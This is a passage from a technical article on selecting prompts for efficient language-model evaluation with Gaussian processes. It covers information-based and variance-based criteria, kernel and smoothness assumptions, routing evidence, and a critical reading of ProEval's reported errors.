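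Mutual information also takes more computation, because every gain involves all the left-out prompts. The plain algorithm needs on the order of n × N⁴ operations to choose n prompts from a pool of N, or 10¹⁴ for 100 prompts from a pool of 1,000. Lazy evaluation cut the time for choosing 50 rainfall locations from 41.3 to 8.7 seconds. Algebra can also reduce the work. Each denominator is the reciprocal of a diagonal entry in the inverse of the left-out scores' covariance matrix, so one inversion, updated after each pick, gives the denominators for all the candidates. This brings the total down to about a billion operations.

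### Information about stated target prompts

Sometimes the evaluator cares about particular prompts, and may not be able to run them. In transductive active learning, Hübotter and colleagues choose the sample that gives the most information about a stated set of targets. Because mutual information is symmetric, the gain from running x can be calculated from x's own score:

½ log(variance of x's score now / variance of x's score if all the target scores were known).

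Suppose one conversion question and one law question need specialist graders whom the evaluator can't afford, and the aim is to predict those two scores from the other four prompts. Knowing the target scores would lower the variance of either remaining conversion question from 1.1 to 0.46, so running one of these questions gives 0.44 nats of information about the targets. The remaining law question gives 0.13 nats and the riddle gives 0. An evaluator who chose by posterior variance would run the riddle first and learn nothing about the targets from it.

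Running the four available prompts more times cannot remove all uncertainty about the two targets. Even if the evaluator knew all four underlying scores exactly, the target conversion question would still have a variance of 0.29 and the target law question 0.75. Hübotter and colleagues call this remaining variance the irreducible uncertainty. They proved that, for common smooth kernels, greedy selection with repeats allowed reduces the variance of every target towards this level as the number of runs grows.

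Their proof assumes diminishing returns. This assumption holds for a Gaussian process if every candidate is also a target. Otherwise it can fail, as in the earlier coin example, and Krause and colleagues show that it can also fail with Gaussian variables.

When every candidate is a target, noise is the only uncertainty left in x's score once all the target scores are known. The formula then reduces to ½ log(1 + v/σ²) and the riddle ranks first again, so naming the whole pool as the target doesn't remove the preference for outliers. Hübotter and colleagues describe a rule, proposed by David MacKay in 1992, that measures the information about each target separately and adds the results. With all six prompts as targets, this gives 2.07 nats for a conversion question, 1.33 for a law question and 1.28 for the riddle. The sum counts information shared by related targets more than once, which favours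 prompts from large groups.

In simulations, choosing by information about the targets beat choosing by posterior variance, and its advantage grew as the targets became a smaller part of the domain. Hübotter and colleagues also used this rule to choose training images for classifiers that had to recognise only a few categories. It beat random selection, though choosing training data is a different task from choosing test prompts.

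### Total variance and A-optimal design

Information measures proportional reductions in variance. In the example with specialist graders, running the second conversion question after the first would lower the target conversion question's variance from 0.42 to 0.33. Running the law question would lower the other target's variance from 1 to 0.77. Both variances would fall by a little over a fifth, so the information gains are almost equal, at 0.124 and 0.129 nats. But the law question would reduce expected squared error by 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the second conversion question.

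An evaluator who wants accurate predictions for individual prompts usually cares about squared error. Total variance reduction measures this directly. The gain from running x is

Σ k(a, x)² / [k(x, x) + σ²],

where the sum runs over all target prompts a and the covariances are the current ones. This is Bayesian A-optimality, since the trace of the covariance matrix is the sum of the variances. With all six prompts as targets, the variances add up to 6.2. A conversion question removes (1² + 0.8² + 0.8²)/1.1 = 2.07 of this, a law question 1.14 and the riddle 1.2²/1.3 = 1.11. The evaluator runs one of each, in that order, and 1.88 remains.

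The riddle does nearly as well as a law question here because total variance reduction counts the full reduction in uncertainty about a prompt's own score. This measure suits an evaluator who will report a score for every prompt in the pool.

Total variance reduction does not always have diminishing returns. Krause and colleagues give an example that we can read as three prompts testing two unrelated skills. The first prompt depends equally on both skills, the second depends more on one, and the third depends more on the other. Running the third prompt removes 0.33 of the variance in the skills if only the first has been run, but 0.42 if the first two have. So the 63% guarantee doesn't apply in general. Das and Kempe showed in 2008 that variance reduction is submodular under an extra condition, which rules out cases where one observation makes another more useful.

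E-optimality, which minimises the variance of the most uncertain combination of scores, is even harder to optimise greedily. If two unrelated prompts have equal variance, running either one leaves the largest eigenvalue unchanged. Both then have zero gain, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing either over a useless prompt.

### Bayesian quadrature for the average score

Bayesian quadrature treats an unknown integral or average as a random quantity and chooses observations that reduce its variance. Huang and colleagues use it to estimate a model's average score. The posterior mean of the average is the average of the posterior means, and its variance is the sum of all N² entries in the posterior covariance matrix, divided by N². The reduction from running x is

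[average covariance between x and the whole pool]² / [k(x, x) + σ²],

where the average includes x itself. In the example, the covariances add up to 12, so the average score has a prior variance of 12/36 = 0.333. For the first pick:

- **Conversion question:** (2.6/6)²/1.1 = 0.171.
- **Law question:** (1.5/6)²/1.1 = 0.057.
- **Riddle:** (1.2/6)²/1.3 = 0.031.

After the evaluator runs one conversion question, the other two each have a variance of 0.418, a covariance of 0.218 with each other and a covariance of 0.073 with the one already run. Running a second conversion question would reduce the variance of the average by only (0.709/6)²/0.518 = 0.027. A law question would reduce it by 0.057, so it comes second. The riddle comes third, with a reduction of 0.031. After these three runs, the standard deviation of the average has fallen from 0.58 to 0.27.

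The formula resembles total variance reduction, but it adds the covariances before squaring them, so negative covariances cancel positive ones. Suppose the two law questions had a covariance of −0.5, because models that do well on one tend to fail the other. A law question's total variance reduction would still be 1.14, but its value for the average would drop from 0.057 to 0.006, because errors on the two questions would mostly offset each other.

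The evaluator can also weight prompts by how often users send similar requests. If riddles made up half of the traffic and the other five prompts a tenth each, running the riddle would reduce the variance of the weighted average by (0.5 × 1.2)²/1.3 = 0.277. A conversion question would reduce it by only 0.061, so the riddle would be the better choice even though it is unrelated to the rest of the pool.

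For a single quantity such as the average, the prompt that most reduces its variance also gives the most information about it. In the example, the first conversion question gives 0.36 nats about the average.

The table compares the gains for the first pick when the whole pool is of interest.

| Criterion | Conversion question | Law question | Riddle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, or entropy with equal noise (nats) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.28 | Learn the whole score function |
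| Mutual information (nats) | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0 | Predict the scores left out |
| Total variance reduction | 2.07 | 1.14 | 1.11 | Keep squared errors small across the pool |
| Variance reduction for the average | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.031 | Estimate the average score |

If the budget covers only one prompt, running the riddle leaves the average with a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.40 for a conversion question. With three runs there is no difference, because an evaluator using information gain also picks one conversion question, one law question and the riddle. Information gain does worse when a pool contains many outliers. With 50 unrelated riddles among 1,000 prompts, the evaluator would run all 50 before anything else. In a real score matrix, some high-variance outliers may be questions with a wrong answer key, which models pass or fail roughly at random.

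### Why the answers don't affect the choice

Like the posterior variance they are built from, none of these gains contains an observed score. The reason lies in how the evaluator's beliefs change after a run. Under a Gaussian process, the log-probability of any set of underlying scores is a quadratic function. Observing a score y on prompt x adds the term

−[y − f(x)]²/(2σ²),

which is a parabola. A different y moves the parabola sideways but leaves its curvature at 1/σ². The curvatures of the prior and of all the observations add up, and their total determines the posterior covariance. So the answers can move the peak, which is the posterior mean, but not the spread around it.

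Suppose the evaluator runs a conversion question. If the score is 2 units above its prior mean, the predictions for the other two rise by 1.45, and if it is 2 units below, they fall by 1.45. In both cases, their variance is 0.42 and the next gains for the average are 0.057, 0.031 and 0.027.

Adapting the list to the answers would therefore be no better than fixing it in advance. The evaluator can also use one list for several target models if the kernel is the same for each.

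This depends on a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise. Krause and colleagues expected sequential choices to do better when the kernel is uncertain. The pattern also fails for right-or-wrong answers, because in a model that gives each prompt a success probability p, the curvature usually depends on p, and the evaluator's estimate of p depends on the answers.

Some models are designed so that the readings affect the covariances. In *Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes*, Andersson, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict Antarctic temperatures and their covariances. The predicted covariances depend on the temperatures already observed, so the best place for the next sensor can also depend on those temperatures.

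With a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise, dangerous and harmless answers change the posterior variances by the same amount. These criteria therefore give an evaluator no more reason to test similar prompts after a serious failure than after a pass. To search for failures, Huang and colleagues use a different rule that also uses the posterior mean.

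## What must be assumed about smoothness, kernels and the space of prompts?

The selection depends entirely on what the evaluator assumes beforehand, because the posterior variances can't reveal a wrong kernel. The evaluator must assume that similar prompts get similar scores, that the chosen kernel describes this similarity correctly, that distances between prompts are meaningful, and that the noise in the scores is Gaussian with the same variance for every prompt.

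### Three versions of smoothness

Lipschitz continuity is the easiest version to interpret. A score function is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of prompts,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If L is 0.5 and the target model scores 0.9 on one prompt, it must score at least 0.7 on any prompt within a distance of 0.4. This limit is certain and needs no probability model.

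The smoothness assumption can also be stated using the kernel. Every kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), with a norm that measures how rough a function is relative to that kernel. On a finite pool of prompts, the squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f, where f lists the scores relative to their prior means and K is the kernel matrix for the whole pool. Suppose the pool contains only two wordings of one question, with prior variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The norm is 0.5 if both score 0.5 above their prior means, but 7.1 if one scores 0.5 above and the other 0.5 below.

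A known upper bound B on the norm gives an uncertainty band. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, quote a standard result: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score on every prompt stays within β posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean throughout the evaluation, where

β = B + R √(2[γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)]).

Here R measures the size of the noise, and γ is the most information that the same number of runs could have given. For a squared exponential kernel with unit variance and length-scale ℓ, the norm bound also implies Lipschitz continuity with L = B/ℓ. The reverse is false, because a function with a sharp corner can be Lipschitz but has infinite norm under this kernel.

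The usual Gaussian process formulas assume instead that the score function is a random draw from the process. A prompt's score then falls within two standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time, averaged over the score functions the process could generate. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, treat the random draw and the bounded norm as separate settings. In a continuous space, the two are incompatible for the common smooth kernels, because a random draw has an infinite norm with probability 1. On a pool of N prompts, the squared norm of a draw averages N, so a draw on 1,000 prompts has a norm of about 32.

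An evaluator usually tests one particular model, but the random-draw assumption gives a guarantee only on average over hypothetical models. That guarantee is of little use if the model being tested is unusual.

### Can anyone know the norm?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that, except in trivial cases, no one can currently derive a numerical bound B on the norm from realistic prior knowledge. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best settings for, say, a robot controller without trying any that score below a safety threshold. SafeOpt uses the uncertainty band to decide which settings are safe, so it needs a value for B. In practice, programmers skip the formula for β and use a constant such as 2 or 3.

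To test this shortcut, the researchers generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 data sets for each. With β = 2, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied enormously from function to function. (Some of this is to be expected, since staying inside the band everywhere is harder than staying inside it at one point.)

SafeOpt also performed badly when B was wrong. When it assumed a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, it tried an unsafe setting in 0.9% of runs overall and in 13% of runs on the worst function. With the correct value it made no unsafe choices, but in 30% of runs it never tried a new setting because the band was too wide to certify any as safe. That share rose to 68% with an assumed norm of 20, so choosing a high value for safety can make the method useless.

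The researchers proposed using a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise instead. If one setting has an observed score of y, another setting at distance d counts as safe when y − E − L × d is above the threshold. Engineers often have some idea of how fast a quantity can change, which is what L limits. In the experiments this version made no unsafe choices and almost always got started, but the researchers had computed L from functions they had generated themselves.

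*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are unknown too, and that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) also does. Both still need the function to have a finite norm under the chosen kernel.

A Lipschitz constant is even harder to justify for text. In *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) search for the instruction that makes a model perform best, and say that Lipschitz continuity cannot readily be assumed for prompts. With right-or-wrong scores, if the target model passes one prompt and fails another at a distance of 0.05, L must be at least 20. Each score then constrains only the scores of prompts within 0.05 of it, so one such pair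 makes the Lipschitz bound almost useless for the entire pool. Success probabilities may change more gradually than single outcomes, but estimating them takes repeated runs.

Still, this criticism matters less for evaluations than for robots. One bad prediction can destroy a robot, but an evaluator who mispredicts a prompt's score uses up only one run and can use the surprising score to improve the kernel. The serious risk for the evaluator is reporting an error bar that is too narrow.

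### Kernel families

The squared exponential kernel assumes extremely smooth score functions, with derivatives of every order. The Matérn family has a parameter ν that controls smoothness. With r for the distance divided by the length-scale, two common members are

Matérn-1/2: exp(−r)

Matérn-3/2: (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r).

Functions drawn with Matérn-1/2 are continuous but jagged, and those drawn with Matérn-3/2 have one derivative. As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared exponential. The table gives the correlation between two prompts' scores under each kernel.

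| Kernel | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Matérn-3/2 | 0.987 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Matérn-1/2 | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

In practice, the kernels differ most on near-duplicate prompts. At r = 0.1, the squared exponential kernel implies that two scores typically differ by 0.10 prior standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for Matérn-1/2. An evaluator who expects small changes in wording to affect scores should prefer the rougher Matérn-1/2 kernel.

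All three kernels are stationary, which means the correlation between two prompts depends only on how far apart they are. This can easily be false in a mixed pool. Rephrasing a trivia question may change nothing, while changing one character in a coding task may change the correct answer.

The linear kernel, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), where φ(x) is the prompt's embedding, makes the much stronger assumption that the score, relative to its prior mean, is a weighted sum of the embedding's d coordinates. The evaluator then has only d weights to learn. Without noise, the scores of d well-chosen prompts would determine every other score in the pool exactly. If the assumption is wrong, the posterior variances will still shrink towards zero, and the evaluator will be confident in bad predictions.

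### A length-scale that is too long

Suppose an embedding places prompts on a line, with arithmetic at 0, drug-dosage calculations at 1, pharmacology at 2, and two contract-law questions at 10 and 10.6. The prior variances are 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The evaluator has run the arithmetic prompt, the pharmacology prompt and the contract-law prompt at 10, and can run one more. The kernel is squared exponential. Its true length-scale is 0.5, but the evaluator has set it to 2.

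| Remaining prompt | Posterior variance, length-scale 0.5 | Posterior variance, length-scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosage | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Second law question | 0.78 | 0.17 |

With the long length-scale, the evaluator runs a second law question instead of the dosage prompt, even though dosage is the only untested topic and the correct length-scale would have selected it. The long length-scale also makes the prediction for dosage overconfident. If arithmetic and pharmacology both scored one unit above their prior means, the predicted dosage score is 1.03 units above its prior mean, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The correct figures are 0.25 and 0.98. A model that does well on arithmetic and pharmacology might still get doses wrong, and the evaluator would miss this because it skipped the dosage prompt.

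A length-scale that is too short does less harm than one that is too long. Prompts then appear unrelated to one another, so the selector scores them nearly equally, and the result is roughly what an arbitrary sample would give.

Fiedler and colleagues found that the length-scale mattered more than the kernel family. Using a squared exponential kernel on functions generated with Matérn-3/2 made essentially no visible difference when the length-scale was right. When the length-scale was four times too long, they report unsafe choices in 12.6% of runs. (They give a rate of 9.4% for the worst single function, which can't be lower than the average, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.)

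### What dimension does to the guarantees

Let γₙ be the maximum information gain, the most nats that any n runs could give about the score function. It limits how much uncertainty can remain after greedy selection. If the evaluator always runs the prompt with the largest posterior variance, each gain is no bigger than the one before. The next gain is therefore at most the average gain so far, which is at most γₙ/n. Since a prompt with posterior variance v has a gain of ½ log(1 + v/σ²), every prompt not yet run must satisfy

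v ≤ σ² [exp(2γₙ/n) − 1].

If γₙ is 50 nats after 100 runs and the noise variance is 0.1, no remaining prompt has a posterior variance above 0.17. This bound shrinks towards zero as the number of runs n increases, if γₙ grows more slowly than n.

Srinivas and colleagues derived growth rates for γₙ in 2010. Vakili and colleagues sharpened the Matérn rate, but their proof needs a condition on the kernel's eigenfunctions. According to Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026), no one has verified this condition for the Matérn or squared exponential kernel. Janz and colleagues avoid the condition and prove matching lower bounds, so their rates can only be improved by constant factors. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) had already improved the squared exponential rate for inputs on a sphere,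 such as embeddings scaled to length 1. The linear rate appears in *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer* (2025).

The table sets the noise variance to 1 and omits all constants. Its last column gives the value of the sharpest rate for 1,000 prompts in 16 dimensions.

| Kernel | Rate from 2010 | Sharpest later rate | n = 1,000, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log n | same | 110 |
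| Squared exponential | (log n)^(d+1) | (log n)^(d+1) / (log log n)^d | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Matérn | n^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))), times logarithms | n^(d/(2ν+d)) | 340 for ν = 3/2 |

With unit prior variance and unit noise variance, one run gives at most ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats, so 1,000 runs give at most 347 nats, whatever the kernel. The 2010 rate for the squared exponential kernel is (ln 1,000)¹⁷, or 1.9 × 10¹⁴, and even the sharpened version is about 14 million times the limit, so neither is useful to the evaluator. The 2010 rate would fall below 0.35 nats per run only after more than 10³² runs. With a raw embedding of 3,584 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, the 2010 rate is about 10³⁰⁰⁹.

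These numbers omit constants that may be tiny, so they don't estimate the actual information gain. One sign of this is that the squared exponential kernel has by far the larger entry, even though it assumes smoother functions than Matérn. The rates describe growth as n becomes larger than any pool an evaluator will ever have.

The linear kernel has a more useful bound because its constants are explicit. For embeddings of length 1, the information gain is at most (d/2) ln[1 + n/(dσ²)], which is 33 nats in 16 dimensions. In 3,584 dimensions, however, 1,000 embeddings could all be at right angles to one another. The scores would then provide no information about one another, and the bound would again be 347 nats.

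An evaluator with a finite pool doesn't need worst-case rates. The 63% guarantee implies that γₙ for the pool is at most the greedy set's information gain divided by 0.632. If 100 greedy picks give 20 nats, no other 100 can give more than 32. Fiedler and colleagues use a similar shortcut for the uncertainty band, replacing γ with a determinant computed from the runs actually made. Both calculations take the kernel as given.

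Distances are also less informative in high dimensions. Random vectors of length 1 in 512 dimensions are nearly all between 1.35 and 1.48 apart, so a kernel based on distance would assign almost every pair about the same similarity. Real embeddings are useful because they are far from random and cluster by topic, but many researchers still reduce the dimension before applying a kernel.

In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) reduce 512-dimensional embeddings to two dimensions before fitting a Gaussian process. They assume that the score is a smooth function over 78 mathematical capabilities, such as factoring expressions. In two dimensions, the sharpened rate for 1,000 runs is 89 nats, which is below the limit. However, their reduction method, t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours together and distorts longer distances, so one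 length-scale may correspond to different distances between the original embeddings in different parts of the map.

To support their assumption, Afkanpour and colleagues showed that capabilities from the same area of mathematics have similar embeddings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the embedded text included the name of the area, which would make the embeddings similar anyway, and similar embeddings don't guarantee similar scores. Each score was also an average over roughly 109 tasks, and averages may well vary smoothly between topics even if results on single prompts don't.

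With a finite pool, the evaluator can avoid distances altogether by taking the kernel from a score matrix.

### Noise

The Gaussian process formulas assume that each score equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. ProEval, by Huang and colleagues, makes this assumption, for example. If a model passes a prompt with probability p, the actual noise variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.01 for p = 0.99. A single value such as 0.16, which is correct for p = 0.8, is 16 times too large for p = 0.99 and about a third too small for p = 0.5.

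The norm-based band suits right-or-wrong scores better because it requires only that the noise be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution of a stated width. Any score between 0 and 1 satisfies this with R = ½. But the band is wide. With B = 2, γ = 30 nats and 95% confidence, β is 6.1, about three times the usual two standard deviations. The evaluator also has to guess B.

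The value of running a prompt again depends on where the noise comes from. If the target model samples its answers, each run gives new information, and averaging four runs cuts the noise variance to a quarter. If the model always gives the same answer, a second run adds no information. What looks like noise is then a fixed quirk of the prompt that the embedding doesn't capture, such as an ambiguous word. A Gaussian process that treats such quirks as ordinary noise will overvalue repeated runs.

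It will also understate the error in the pool's average score, because that average includes the quirks of the unrun prompts. For 100 runs from a pool of 1,000 and a quirk variance of 0.1, this adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 3.8 points for a random sample, but it would matter for a claim of accuracy within one point.

### Are model scores smooth over prompts?

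Most of the recent evidence comes from routing, the task of sending each user's prompt to the model likely to handle it best. A simple router finds a new prompt's k nearest neighbours in embedding space among prompts with known scores, then averages each model's scores on them. This works well only if each model gets similar scores on nearby prompts.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that nearest-neighbour routers matched or beat more complex ones, including neural networks, and attributed this to strong "locality" in embedding space. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) similarly found on five benchmarks that trained routers ranked the models for a given prompt hardly better than nearest neighbours did, improving a measure of correct ordering by at most 0.006. However, these comparisons only show that complex methods get little or no more out of the embeddings than simple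 ones, which may be because the embeddings contain little useful information.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, studied two collections of prompts, RouterBench and SPROUT, each assembled from six or seven existing datasets. Among a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, 95.5% came from the same dataset in RouterBench and 97.3% in SPROUT. Routing each prompt to the model that did best on its dataset was competitive with nearest-neighbour routing. Within a single dataset and topic, neighbours were closer in difficulty than random pairs, but the difference was small on RouterBench and larger on SPROUT.

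They then removed each dataset in turn and tried to route its prompts using the others. About 80% of a prompt's neighbours came from just one other dataset, which was rarely the most informative one. Nearest neighbours did no better than always choosing the best single model. After subtracting a penalty for cost, nearest neighbours scored 0.6615 against the single model's 0.6618 on RouterBench, and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on SPROUT.

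Torti and colleagues replaced the ordinary text embedding with the internal state of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after it had processed the prompt. This raised the nearest-neighbour results to 0.7007 and 0.7731. The new neighbours more often shared the prompt's answer format, but this didn't explain the entire improvement. Evaluators who use a standard text embedding for convenience may be measuring the wrong kind of similarity.

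A small experiment in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) shows how a topic effect can look like smoothness. The researchers placed 48 questions in a space built from the internal states of five models. Pythia, one of the five, got the same result on neighbouring questions 90% of the time, compared with 50% when the researchers shuffled the results. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and passed 21 of the 24 factual ones. Among the factual questions alone, agreement was 83%, against 77% after shuffling, a difference that could easily be chance. A harder set of 40 factual questions gave 83% against 78%. These results show no clear sign of smoothness within a topic, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

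Scores seem to be smooth between topics but only weakly smooth within them. A selector that relies on embeddings may therefore do little more than spread the budget across topics, which an evaluator could also do with topic labels and random sampling. In a benchmark that covers one narrow subject, the embeddings may give the selector almost no useful information.

Rewording is a harder test, because two wordings of the same question should have almost identical embeddings. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, the researchers tried several alternative instructions in English and in local languages. The average scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 3.2 points, depending on the model and language. But changes on individual questions can cancel out in an average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the variance across wordings for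 each question separately from the variance of the dataset's average. The per-question variance is the relevant one for a kernel.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate under each of two wordings, but it answers 10% of questions correctly under only one of them. The correlation between a question's two scores is then 1 − 0.10/(2 × 0.16) = 0.69, so a kernel that assigns the two wordings a correlation of 0.99 greatly overstates how well one score predicts the other. The overstatement would be greater for a phrase that triggers unusual behaviour but barely changes the embedding.

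The embeddings aren't fixed either. Many embedding models take an instruction along with the text, and *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows that their benchmark scores depend on its wording. Some models' published scores were well below what other reasonable wordings gave, and others were well above. An evaluator should repeat the selection with a second embedding model or instruction and see how much of the list changes.

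### Checks before trusting the kernel

All the useful checks compare predictions with scores on prompts that the selector did not choose. Greedy picks make a poor test set because the selector favours unusual prompts. The evaluator can reserve part of the budget for a random sample of, say, 50 prompts. Another option is to test the method on an earlier model whose scores on the full pool are already known, which uses none of the budget.

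**Held-out likelihood** rewards predictions that are both accurate and honest about their uncertainty. For a predicted mean m and a total variance s² (posterior variance plus noise), an observed score y earns

−½ ln(2πs²) − (y − m)²/(2s²).

The natural comparison is a model without correlations, which always predicts the prior mean. In the dosage example, the model with the overlong length-scale is 1.3 ahead of this baseline if the dosage score is one unit above its mean, and 9.7 behind if the score is one unit below. It would have to be right about seven times for every such mistake to break even. For right-or-wrong scores, the evaluator should use the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

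**Interval coverage** is the share of held-out scores that fall inside their predicted intervals. Of 50 scores, about 47 or 48 should fall inside their 95% intervals. If the intervals are sound and the errors are independent, seven or more misses would occur about 1% of the time. This check works for graded scores. For right-or-wrong scores, the evaluator can instead group prompts by predicted pass rate and check that, for example, about 70% of those predicted at 70% were passed. Very wide intervals also achieve good coverage, so the evaluator should use coverage alongside the likelihood.

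**A shuffled kernel** tests whether the similarities contain any information. The evaluator randomly reassigns the embeddings among the prompts, refits the Gaussian process and records the held-out likelihood, then repeats this a few hundred times. If the real kernel doesn't clearly beat the shuffled ones, it is no use for selection. The evaluator should then repeat the test, swapping embeddings only between prompts on the same topic. The Pythia result did not hold up under this comparison. A kernel that beats the full shuffle but not the within-topic one captures only the topic labels, so the evaluator can instead sample prompts at random from each topic.

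## How well do Gaussian-process selectors estimate a model's score?

The main test case is ProEval, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026 and presented at ICML. Huang and colleagues claim that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer prompts than competing methods to estimate a model's average score within one percentage point. Their results are strong when the kernel comes from earlier models' scores on the same prompts, but greedy selection adds little or makes the estimate worse when the kernel comes from text embeddings.

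### Two ways to build the kernel

The score-based kernel is the ordinary sample covariance. Let yᵢ(x) be the score of earlier model i on prompt x, and ȳ(x) the average over N earlier models. Then ȳ(x) serves as the prior mean, and

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ [yᵢ(x) − ȳ(x)] [yᵢ(x′) − ȳ(x′)] / (N − 1).

ProEval scores a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Suppose that, of five earlier models, the same two fail prompts A and B. Each prompt then has a variance of 0.3, and their covariance is also 0.3, so their correlation is 1. If one of those two models is the only one to fail prompt C, the correlation between A and C is 0.61.

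For a new benchmark without earlier scores, ProEval falls back on a Matérn kernel computed from text embeddings. The raw version uses embeddings straight from an OpenAI embedding model. The tuned version first transforms them with a small neural network, which is trained on earlier models' results to place prompts with similar results close together.

### The selection loop

With the prior mean and kernel in place, ProEval repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

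1. For every prompt not yet run, compute how much running it would reduce the variance of the pool's average score (the Bayesian quadrature criterion described earlier).
2. Run the prompt with the largest reduction on the target model and record a 0 or a 1.
3. Update the posterior mean and covariance.
4. Average the posterior means over the whole pool to get the new estimate.

The final estimate therefore includes a prediction for every prompt, and the prompts that were run make up only a small part of it. With 15 earlier models, all the uncertainty under the score-based kernel fits in a 15 × 15 table, so each update takes little compute even for a very large pool.

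### What the experiment measured

Huang and colleagues evaluated 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine datasets. Five test reasoning or knowledge: GSM8K and SVAMP (school mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps), GQA (questions about images) and the professional-law part of MMLU. The other four are safety datasets, in which the models judge whether comments, conversations or images are harmful, and a failure is a disagreement with the human labels. These four don't test whether a model's own answers are harmful.

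Each pool contained 700 to 2,000 prompts, and the budget was 1% of the pool, so each estimate used 7 to 20 runs. In the default setting, the researchers had other models' scores on the benchmark and the target model's scores on the other benchmarks.

The table shows the error in percentage points when the target model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Random sample" is the plain average score on randomly chosen prompts. The other columns use ProEval's estimator, with either random or greedily chosen prompts.

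| Dataset | Random sample | Raw embeddings, random | Raw embeddings, greedy | Earlier scores, random | Earlier scores, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety) | 10.0 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (safety) | 10.8 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 9.1 | 17.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw (safety) | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU law | 6.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
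| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat (safety) | 6.4 | 8.2 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With the score-based kernel, greedy selection beat the random sample and four importance-weighted methods on all nine datasets. With raw embeddings, it did worse than the random sample on seven datasets, and worse than random prompts with the same estimator on five. The tuned embeddings, which are not in the table, had an average error of 7.3 points with greedy prompts and 5.6 with random ones. Huang and colleagues' claim that ProEval's variants "consistently outperform all baselines" is therefore true only of the score-based kernel.

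These numbers are noisy. The random-prompt columns average only five draws, and the greedy columns contain a single result per dataset because the algorithm always picks the same list. An error of 0.2 points from 15 prompts must be partly luck. Random sampling is also a weak baseline at such small budgets. The published errors imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash fails about 4% of SVAMP, so a sample of seven prompts usually contains zero or one failure, which gives an estimate of 0% or 14%. Reporting a failure rate of 0% without running any prompts would have been off by about 4 points, a smaller error than that of either random sampling or the raw embeddings.

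### Prior knowledge or a better choice of prompts?

The column with random prompts and the score-based kernel separates the effect of the estimator from the effect of prompt selection. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the plain average with ProEval's estimator cuts the mean error from 6.7 to 2.7 points with prompts still chosen at random. Choosing the prompts greedily cuts it to 1.5. About four-fifths of the improvement thus comes from the earlier models' scores and the rest from the choice of prompts.

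The results for all 16 models give a steadier picture. Two of the models can't process images, which leaves 140 combinations of model and dataset. Over all of them, the plain average of a random sample had a mean error of 7.5 points. ProEval's estimator had these mean errors:

| Kernel | Random prompts | Greedy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Tuned embeddings | 5.8 | 6.9 |
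| Earlier scores | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Greedy selection clearly helped only with the score-based kernel, where it beat random prompts in 95 combinations and lost in 36. With raw embeddings it made almost no difference, and with tuned embeddings it made the estimates worse. This fits the earlier finding that scores are only weakly smooth within a topic.

The score-based kernel with greedy prompts still beat the random sample in 116 of the 140 combinations, but the combinations aren't independent because they reuse the same earlier models and prompts.

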